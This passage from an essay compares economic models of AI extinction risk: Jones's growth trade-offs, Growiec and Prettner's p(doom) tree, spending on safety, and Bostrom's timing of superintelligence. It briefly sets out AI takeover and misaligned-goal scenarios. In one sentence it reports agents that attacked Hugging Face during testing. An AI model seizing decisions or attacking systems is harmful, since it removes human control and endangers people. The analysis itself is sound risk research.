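The answer is also very sensitive to the risk. At 2% a year, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so the planner never starts. Running AI is worthwhile only if the risk is below g/v, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up" and presents the model as a way to see which assumptions matter. The value of life can also change the decision. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) puts American consumption at $56,000, which would lower v to about 4.5. At a 2% risk, the planner would then run AI for about five years.

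Jones chose 10% growth to be generous to AI, since the American economy has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. At a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner uses AI only if it brings growth above 6%. The forecasters, economists and members of the public who expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year would need the risk to be below about 0.4% a year to justify using AI.

The simple model also assumes no economic growth without AI. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a commentary written for effective altruists, adds growth of 2% a year when AI is switched off. In the case closest to Jones's forty years, the best length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15. In another case, the planner no longer uses AI at all, because people still get richer without it.

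The answer also depends on the source of the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the risk of having a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the risk of each advance to a stronger model. Suppose people halve AI-driven growth to 5% a year. If the risk comes from use, it stays at 1% a year, and Jones's planner would shut AI down because each year now brings too little benefit. If the risk comes from advances, it halves along with growth, and the planner would take eighty years to reach the same 55-fold gain at the same total risk.

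### When more money stops helping

Economists describe how quickly extra wealth loses its value with a number called risk aversion. The logarithm corresponds to 1. At 2, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of money can lift. If today's consumption counts as 1 and a year of life is worth six years of it, wellbeing at consumption c is:

7 − 1/c

The average American today therefore scores 6 out of a possible 7. Infinite wealth would improve that person's life by only a sixth, while extinction would take away all of it.

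In Jones's model, the planner stops accepting extinction risk in exchange for faster growth once a year of life is worth g/d years of consumption, where g is the annual growth rate and d is the annual risk. This rule holds for any level of risk aversion. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the threshold is 10 years of consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, where c is consumption relative to its starting level. This value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by about 57%, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4%. At a risk aversion of 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total risk of about 2%.

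Jones prefers values above 1, partly because below that wellbeing has no ceiling, and if AI could bring infinite consumption, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Most people would probably see that as a fault in the formula. But a ceiling is also a strong assumption when it is so close to the wellbeing of an average American. Someone who thinks AI could make life several times better, in ways that have little to do with consumption, won't accept that today's Americans already have six-sevenths of the highest possible wellbeing.

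Jones also points out that poorer people have more to gain. For someone who consumes half as much as the average American and has the same risk aversion of 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of their consumption. A planner acting only for such people would run AI for about eleven years and accept a risk of about 11%. But everyone would share that risk, including people who would gain much less.

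### Longer lives and future generations

In Jones's second model, people face the extinction risk only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. In some versions, AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept.

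| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of at most 7.1%. Today's wellbeing is one-seventh below its ceiling, and ordinary growth would deliver half the value of closing that gap anyway. Faster growth can therefore add only the other half of that one-seventh, or 7.1%.

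Longer lives make a much larger difference because they have no such ceiling. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, and people die at 1% a year, so future wellbeing loses 2% of its value each year. If AI halves the death rate, the total falls to 1.5%. A steady stream of wellbeing is then worth a third more, and the planner would risk a quarter of it to get it:

1 − 1.5% ÷ 2% = 25%

Faster growth justifies the remaining four or five percentage points of extinction risk. For a planner who is already rich, nearly all of the case for accepting a large risk therefore rests on medical benefits.

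That case depends on AI halving death rates, which Jones assumes for illustration, and on there being no safer way to get the same cures. If slower medical research or narrower AI systems could deliver half of the cures, the planner should count only the other half as a reason to take the risk. If only advanced AI can deliver them, waiting means more people die before the cures arrive, which is the central concern of Nick Bostrom's models of delay.

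When AI brings only wealth, concern for future generations makes the planner more careful. When Jones lowers the planner's discount rate so that the distant future counts for much more, the acceptable extinction risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If the planner doesn't discount the future at all, the acceptable risk falls to zero.

But when AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and the planner counts every additional person. He shows that the acceptable risk can be high even without endless population growth. If the number of births each year is fixed instead, doubling lifespans doubles the number of people alive, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk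 of up to 50%.

*An Extension for EAs* traces this effect to total utilitarianism, the view that twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. A planner who cared about average wellbeing would have no reason to risk humanity's survival for a larger population. The 91% also depends on a discount rate that Jones picked to bring the value of the long-lived future close to infinity. He acknowledges that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject.

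### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper first circulated in 2025, reach a much stricter conclusion. The title uses a common shorthand for the existential risk from AI. They divide it into four questions. Does transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrive within a given period (p₁)? Does it take over the important decisions (p₂)? Do its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃)? If they don't, does it fail to correct its goals when circumstances change (p₄)? Disaster follows from a yes to the third or fourth question:

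p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Someone who answers 50% to all four questions gets about 19%. The other branches end in ordinary growth without transformative AI, faster growth with people still in charge, or "cornucopia", in which a well-behaved AI runs a fully automated economy.

AI could cause disaster in several ways. It might not care about people. It might pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something people need, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal. Its growth might have side effects that build up unnoticed. It might also stop working after people come to depend on it. Jones's models do not account for the slower of these disasters.

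Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. This rules out very fast growth with people still in control, which many people hope for. If such growth is possible, people could have much of the benefit with less of the danger, and they wouldn't have to choose between takeover and ordinary growth.

In the central case, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, and the planner discounts the future by 3% a year. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept. It also shows how late extinction would have to come, if it were certain, for AI to still be worthwhile.

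| Risk aversion | Highest immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They consider 1.5 realistic, so their headline figure for acceptable risk is 0.28%. If disaster would not strike until fifty years after takeover, the planner would accept a risk of about 1.2%. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never builds the AI. Changing the growth rate moves the headline figure only between 0.11% at 5% growth and 0.30% at 40%.

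Jones's planner, with an even higher risk aversion of 2, accepted an extinction risk of nearly 5%. The results differ mainly because the models value life differently. Jones chose his formula to match what Americans seem to pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. That figure looks more like annual spending in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At a risk aversion of 1.5, it implies that people today have more than 99.5% of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could give them, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

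Keeping their growth rates, discount rate and risk aversion but using Jones's value of life changes the answer greatly. Wellbeing then has a ceiling of 8 and starts 2 below it, and growth closes the gap at half the growth rate:

without AI: 8 ÷ 0.03 − 2 ÷ (0.03 + 0.5 × 0.0175) ≈ 215
with AI: 8 ÷ 0.03 − 2 ÷ (0.03 + 0.5 × 0.30) ≈ 256
highest acceptable risk: 1 − 215 ÷ 256 ≈ 16%

The acceptable risk is more than fifty times the headline figure of 0.28%, without any change in what AI can do. People's everyday choices between money and safety suggest that a year of life is worth less than hundreds of years of consumption, though some readers may disagree. The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence against building AI.

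Growiec and Prettner acknowledge another weakness, which Jones's models share. The models use a single number to represent how people spread consumption over time, how they feel about financial risk and how much extinction risk humanity should take, though these may have little to do with one another. Someone who insures a car and saves for retirement may have no settled view about risking human extinction. Growiec and Prettner also suspect that the decision will fall to a few political leaders and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks, in which case the average person's caution would have little influence.

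### What safety is worth and what to spend on it

If people are going to build the technology anyway, the planner must decide how much consumption to give up to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate this assuming that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption and, again, that AI brings 30% growth. Their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance of disaster fifty years later, the planner would give up about 25%.

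Giving up 87.5% of consumption is less extreme than it sounds. At 30% growth, consumption doubles about every 2.3 years, so people would be roughly seven years behind where they would otherwise have been. They would still be very poor at first, and a sensible planner would surely let them pay later. The calculation also assumes that the money removes the risk completely, so it measures only what eliminating the risk would be worth. A government needs to know how much its spending would reduce the risk.

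In the starting case of his 2025 paper, Jones assumes a 1% extinction risk over the next ten years. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he recommends spending 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

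Changing one assumption at a time gives recommended spending of between 5.9% of GDP, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 29.5%, if the planner also gives some weight to future people. Jones then ran ten million simulations with a range of values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The average recommended spending was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases. Gilson (2026) puts that at more than $310 billion a year for the United States, and quotes Jones as saying that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

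Jones supports this by comparing it to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost about 4% of GDP while responding to a disease with a death rate of roughly 0.3%. In a simpler calculation, he values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

But that simpler calculation seems to contradict Jones's main result. In his starting case, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which reduces the risk most, buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Yet Jones recommends spending more than one and a half years' GDP over the decade.

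Jones's equations appear to include ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year of the consumption people give up to fund it. If all ten years of lost consumption are included, the recommended spending in his starting case falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Spending is then worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%, or if the planner also values future people. With the weight on future people that produced Jones's 29.5% figure, a 1% risk would justify spending about 5% of GDP. His simulation results have the same problem, so his claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases needs better support.

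The correction matters less to people who think the danger is large. Optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk over ten years is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones notes that the median AI researcher in a large survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, though the survey didn't limit the question to the next ten years.

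All of these figures also depend on a guess about how much spending would reduce the risk. Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. Forethought's researchers doubted that new AI safety projects could absorb even tens of billions of dollars within two years, so most of a $310 billion budget would probably go unspent or be wasted at first. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. Even if spending has grown a hundredfold since then, it is still far below 1% of American GDP. There is a strong case for spending more, though we can't tell from these models how much more.

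### What an earlier date changes

An earlier AGI date has no direct effect on how long Jones's first planner runs AI, because time in the model starts when people switch the AI on, whether in 2028 or 2048.

The arrival date matters indirectly, because people will probably be richer by 2048. At a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops using the AI once consumption is 57% above today's level, which ordinary growth of 2% a year would reach in about 23 years. If the AI becomes available now, the planner uses it for 4.5 years. If it becomes available in twenty years, the planner uses it for about six months, and if it becomes available a few years after that, the planner doesn't use it at all. For a given level of danger, an earlier arrival makes the risk slightly more worth taking, because people have less to lose.

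However, the risk is unlikely to be the same at both dates. If AGI arrives before researchers know how to control it, the annual risk will be higher, and in Jones's logarithmic case a rise from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from forty years to zero. His first paper treats the risk as fixed, though he notes that it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. A forecast of AGI's arrival matters to these models mostly through its effect on the annual risk.

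In Growiec and Prettner's tree, a forecast of earlier AGI raises p₁, the chance that transformative AI arrives within the chosen period. If the other three probabilities stay at 50%, raising p₁ from 50% to 80% raises p(doom) from 19% to 30%. The risk their planner would accept at the moment of takeover doesn't change, because it depends on growth, patience and the value of life, which the forecast doesn't affect.

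An earlier date has a clearer effect on spending on protection. Jones recommends spending 10.2% of GDP a year if the danger is twenty years away, 15.8% if it is ten years away and 16.9% if it is five. Correcting the figures to count the full cost of each year's spending widens the gap, to about 6%, 16% and 28% for a 10% risk. A shorter wait leaves fewer years to pay for the same protection, and the people it saves would tend to have more years left to live.

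Money can't always make up for lost time. Gan models the period between the automated coder and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, using the AI Futures Project's judgements about speed and danger. To keep the hazard near 1% a month, safety research would have to cut the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or nearly six halvings. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17 months. If researchers had already achieved two of those halvings before the automated coder arrived, the rest would take about 11 months, but an earlier arrival gives them less chance to get that head start.

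## When is delaying deployment worth its cost?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs the safety that delaying superintelligence could bring against the lives that would be lost while waiting for its cures. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who may gain by waiting for a better surgeon but could die during the wait. He thinks the comparison to Russian roulette is wrong because nobody is safe without superintelligence, since about 170,000 people die every day.

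### The price of one year

About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8.2 billion:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

Suppose that a superintelligence would end these deaths if it were aligned, meaning that it did what people would want, and would kill everyone if it were misaligned. If deployment is delayed by a year, 0.7% of the people now alive will die in the meantime. Lowering the chance of killing everyone by one percentage point saves, on average, 1% of them. The delay saves lives on balance only if it lowers that chance by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

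This sum makes several assumptions:

- Superintelligence is ready to deploy today, so a year's delay postpones its benefits by a full year.
- If it is aligned, all deaths stop immediately. Real treatments would need trials, factories and clinics. If superintelligence prevented only half of all deaths, the break-even would fall to about 0.35 points.
- If it is misaligned, everyone dies, and nothing milder or worse happens.
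- The delay changes nothing else. No extra war or pandemic breaks out in the meantime, and no rival deploys a more dangerous system first.
- Every death is an equal loss, whether the person is nine or ninety, and a 1% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 1% of people.
- Only people alive today count, so the loss of all future generations adds nothing to the cost of extinction.

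The last assumption is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only for how it affects particular people. On an impersonal view, people who might exist later also count.

The figure of 0.7 points also assumes that the risk is small. If superintelligence would still have a 50% chance of killing everyone after the delay, the people who died while waiting would have had only a 50% chance of being saved, so the break-even figure would be half as large.

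How long deployment is worth delaying depends on how quickly safety improves. If a delay would do nothing to make AI safer, even one year is too long. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the first year of delay lowers it by two percentage points, nearly three times the break-even. After about ten years the risk is down to 7%, so another year would remove only about 0.7 points, and further delay is no longer worthwhile.

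### Forty years against 1,400

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives an average of about 1,400 more years. His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now, with a probability x of killing everyone, and never launching it. Launching raises life expectancy if:

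(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97.1%

The threshold would be 98.6% if life after the launch were also twice as good, but 33.3% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life.

When readers took this to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, Bostrom denied it. He said the model shows only that, on its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk below that level. It leaves out how the gains are distributed and whether the thousandth year of life is worth as much as the fortieth. His paper also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

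The choice between now and never is also unrealistic, because most of the dispute is about how long to wait. Bostrom himself notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

### Waiting for safer AI

In the next model, the risk of disaster falls by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying at a constant rate. The best time to launch is when another year's improvement in safety would no longer make up for another year of deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress. The table shows the results when safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row adds a consideration to the one above.

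| What the model includes | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future favors a longer delay, because most of the 1,400 years lie so far ahead that they count for very little. A better life after launch favors a shorter delay, but even if that life were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the risk were below about 34%. At a higher risk, people could still improve their chance of reaching that life by waiting.

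The last row allows for the fact that most people don't value twice as many years twice as much. Bostrom uses a fairly mild version of this effect, taken from research in health economics. Someone with these preferences would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling the value of their remaining years, as measured before this adjustment. Many people would surely refuse that bet, and they should want a longer delay than the table shows. Even so, the risk at the launch of superintelligence is between 18% and 21% in all three columns of that row.

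Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. With a 50% risk today and only years of life counted, the best delay is 1.7 years if research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, and 9.4 years if it removes 10%. If it removes only 1%, the best delay is zero, because people would die faster than their chances improved. (One of the paper's figures looks like a misprint. For a 95% risk and 1% progress it gives a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.)

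A more serious problem is that Bostrom's model overstates the death rate. He turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day works out to about 0.75% a year. Most people alive today will die decades from now, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than his model implies.

If his formula used the actual death rate, someone facing a 20% risk, as in the first row of the table, would wait about eleven years instead of eight months, and would launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%. (The wait would be slightly shorter in practice, because today's population will die faster as it ages.) The correction matters less once the model includes discounting and a better life after launch, when the wait increases from zero to about two and a half years. His advice to launch almost immediately at moderate risks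 therefore depends partly on a death rate more than three times too high.

### Fast development, then a short pause

In the models so far, superintelligence is ready to launch. A more elaborate version separates the years before AGI exists from a deliberate pause between its creation and full deployment. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow once they had solved the easier problems.

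In his scenarios, research reduces risk by 5% or 10% a year before AGI arrives. The rate jumps to 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, then falls to 25% for the following year. It returns to 5% or 10% for five years, then drops to 2%. The 16 months of faster progress nearly halve the risk, a reduction that would take almost 13 years at 5% a year.

If those months are so productive, it can make sense to reach them sooner. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20% and safety improves by 5% a year before AGI arrives. If people could freely choose when to build and deploy AGI, the best plan in the model would be to build it immediately, pause for about 16 months and then deploy it, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the risk today is 80%, speeding up no longer helps, and the best plan is to let AGI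 arrive on schedule and then pause for 2.2 years.

His reason for expecting a burst of progress is plausible, but nobody has measured how large it would be. The lengths of the pauses he recommends mostly follow from the lengths he assumed for the phases. He often recommends a pause of 1.3 years because that is when fast progress ends in his model. If fast progress lasted three years, many of the pauses would be longer.

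The model also assumes that danger arises only at deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them. A much more capable system could do serious damage during a pause meant to make it safe.

Speeding up is also a bad plan if the pause then fails to happen. In the five-year example, rushing to AGI and deploying it immediately would carry a 20% risk, compared with about 15% if AGI arrived on schedule and was deployed without a pause. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because that needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and ChinaTalk estimates America's lead over China at six to seven months. Neither is long enough for a 16-month pause unless competitors also agree to wait.

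He lists many ways a pause could make things worse. It might come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again, push development into military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. These dangers also apply to the slowdowns that company leaders called for in 2026, though a short wait between models is less likely to become permanent than an international ban.

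Developers may do better to adjust the length of a pause as they test the system than to fix it in advance. In another version of the model, they don't know how dangerous the system is and learn from repeated tests. They launch early if it keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. When AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year before then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the wait and slightly raises the risk. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each one 80% of the time. Better tests would presumably help more if developers acted on the results.

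Medical progress without superintelligence would also justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for safer AI with a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. A reader complained that he treats anti-aging treatments as a side case instead of estimating how likely they are. The criticism is fair, because delay loses these lives only if superintelligence is the quickest way to save them.

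### A nearer date and a longer pause

If AGI arrives earlier, there is less time for safety research beforehand, so more of it has to happen during the pause before deployment. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause for each of four arrival dates. The table uses the scenarios in which safety improves by 5% a year before AGI. "Today's risk" is the risk of launching superintelligence immediately, and the risks at launch follow from Bostrom's assumed rates of progress.

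| AGI arrives in | Best pause if today's risk is 20% | Risk at launch | Best pause if today's risk is 80% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.3 years | 10% | 6.3 years | 32% |
| 5 years | 9 months | 9% | 2.2 years | 31% |
| 10 years | 4 months | 8% | 1.3 years | 25% |
| 20 years | 4 months | 5% | 1.3 years | 15% |

Someone who thinks launching AGI today would carry an 80% risk, and whose forecast of its arrival moves from twenty years away to five, should want a pause nearly a year longer. The risk at launch would still roughly double, from 15% to 31%. The longer pause doesn't make up for the lost years of research because progress slows after the easy gains, and people keep dying during the pause, which limits how long it is worth waiting.

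If the risk is very low, AGI's arrival date hardly affects how long to delay deployment. At a risk of 1% today, the best pause is zero in all four cases. So people who accept the same nearer forecast but disagree about the danger can also disagree about whether extra years of delay are worthwhile.

If AGI arrives sooner, companies and governments will also have less time to negotiate a long pause, so preparing for one is more urgent.

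### Who gets the extra years?

Individuals differ widely from the averages. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for safer AI, while someone with a terminal illness may not survive the year. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Many ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this priority favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have fewer years left.

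Bostrom considers an opposing view, which he calls the "full cup". On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer adds little. The young would then have the most to lose from a risky launch, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom thinks this intuition comes from the illness and loneliness that often accompany old age, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it only measured trade-offs within a single year, so it can't show what additional centuries of life would be worth.

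His argument about the poor also assumes that they would get the treatments. Suppose that only one person in a hundred gains the 1,400 years and everyone else keeps their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then about 54 years, and under the simple model, launching is still worthwhile at any risk up to 25%. But 99% of people would risk their lives and gain nothing. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might gain much more than others, but leaves the question out of his paper.

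One reader pointed out that Bostrom's model does not distinguish between a 97% chance of killing everyone and the certain killing of 97% of people to extend the lives of the rest. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that his models leave out. The reader also noted that humanity could recover if 3% of people survived, but not if everyone died.

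Other readers worried about a superintelligence that obeys a few powerful people, who could then treat everyone else as they liked. Some of the results might be worse than death. If so, even the 97% calculation overstates the case for launching, since it counts every outcome other than extinction as a success.

### Children, grandchildren and everyone after them

Many people would not trade their children's future for a longer life of their own. Bostrom agrees that an old person might prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake. But a young person might prefer an earlier one for a grandparent's sake, and he thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

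The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this calculation covers only people who are already alive, and so leaves out his own concern for future generations. He suspects that most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% risk of AI killing everyone. He offers no survey to support this, though Bostrom doesn't show that people want the choices that come out best in his models either. Häggström also complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

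He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then disown it. That seems too harsh, because the restriction is in the paper's title and abstract. Bostrom also told readers that he would not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete theory. He regards it as one part of a broader view, and thinks this part deserves study on its own. But readers can easily lose sight of the restriction. The abstract, which Marginal Revolution shared in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), doesn't mention that counting future people could reverse the advice.

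In the same discussion, Bostrom argued that governments spend far more on today's citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste, so a person-affecting view is closer to real politics than one that counts all future people equally. A critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity ends. The critic is right, and it is possible to calculate how much that concern changes the answer. Suppose someone values humanity's survival as much as k extra years of their own life. If humanity would survive without superintelligence, the threshold in the simple model becomes:

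x < 1 − (40 + k) ÷ (1,400 + k)

If k is 100, the highest acceptable risk falls only from 97% to 91%, so a modest concern for the future leaves the person-affecting result mostly intact. If k is 1,400, which makes humanity's survival matter as much as the person's own vastly extended life, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%. If k is 100,000, a very strong concern for the future, it falls to 1.3%, which overturns the result.

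In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) considered what follows if future people count fully. A civilisation with very advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, and every year of delay in developing that technology means that some of those lives never happen. He concluded that people who want the greatest total happiness should still prioritise safety over speed, because extinction would lose all of those lives and a delay only a small fraction.

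Suppose the good future would last a billion years. A one-year delay would then lose a billionth of it, while reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it on average. That reduction would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years. The break-even risk reduction for a one-year delay falls from 0.7 percentage points, when only living people count, to 0.0000001 percentage points.

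Even in 2003, Bostrom thought that people with person-affecting views should accept a modified version of this conclusion. His 2026 paper shows how large the modification can be. The two papers answer different moral questions, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone deciding what to do has to judge how much weight each question deserves.

Philosophers dispute both answers. Person-affecting views usually imply that, other things being equal, nobody has a duty to create happy people. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024) argues that all such views have implausible implications. On the other side, as Harris outlines in *Summary*, David Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is not overwhelmingly important if the risk is high. Suppose a civilisation that survived the arrival of superintelligence still faced a 1% risk of extinction every century. It would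 last about 10,000 years on average, rather than a billion, and a one-percentage-point reduction in AI risk would be worth a delay of about 100 years, which is still far longer than any that company leaders proposed in 2026.

### Why selfish actors launch sooner

A simple model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 shows how much depends on whose survival the decision-maker cares about. Each year of waiting brings some risk of catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war, but also makes superintelligence safer. The best time to launch comes when the chance of success is growing, in proportion to its size, exactly as fast as the background risk is using it up. If a fixed share of the AI risk disappears each year, the decision-maker should launch once the AI risk falls to:

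background risk ÷ (background risk + annual rate of safety progress)

If safety progress cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, someone who wants humanity to survive and thinks the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year would delay deployment until the AI risk fell to about 1%. People who care mainly about their own survival, or their government's, face greater dangers while they wait. The table applies the same formula to them.

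| What the decision-maker fears while waiting | Risk per year | AI risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.1% | 1% |
| Own death, at the world's average rate | 0.7% | 7% |
| Destruction of own government | 1% | 9% |
| Own death, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 20% |
| Own death, for someone very old or ill | 10% | 50% |

The figures for governments and individuals are illustrations. They show that a rational leader who accepts the same estimates as everyone else can still launch much earlier than would be best for humanity as a whole. A leader who expects to lose power soon might behave like the person in the last row.

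A worrying implication of the forum model is that publishing a new safety technique could increase existential risk. If the technique lowered the AI risk from 15% to 5%, a government willing to launch at 9% would do so immediately, even though humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 1%.

Without the technique, the same government would have waited about five years and then launched at 9% risk instead of 5%. Publishing the technique therefore raises the risk only if something would have stopped the government during those five years, such as an international agreement or a more careful rival that built a safe system first.

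## What if the risk cannot be estimated or undone?

The models of growth and delay all require an estimate of the chance that advanced AI kills everyone, and a change of a few percentage points can reverse the policy they imply. Experts' estimates differ by far more than that. Extinction would also be permanent, so nobody could reverse a decision based on a wrong estimate.

### What the risk estimates measure

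In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. By December 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median may be less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds. The gap between the median and the mean matters more for cost-benefit analysis. If one adviser puts the risk at 2%, another at 30%, and each is equally likely to be right, the planner faces a 16% risk. A planner who trusts all the researchers equally should therefore use the mean, which is nearly twice the median.

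Large language models gave an answer similar to the researchers'. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the results of asking 241 models from 33 developers the survey's question. Their agreement is hardly independent confirmation, because the models learned from human writing, which may include the survey itself.

Other studies ask about less extreme outcomes. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The institute also asked about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI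 progresses before 2030:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt.

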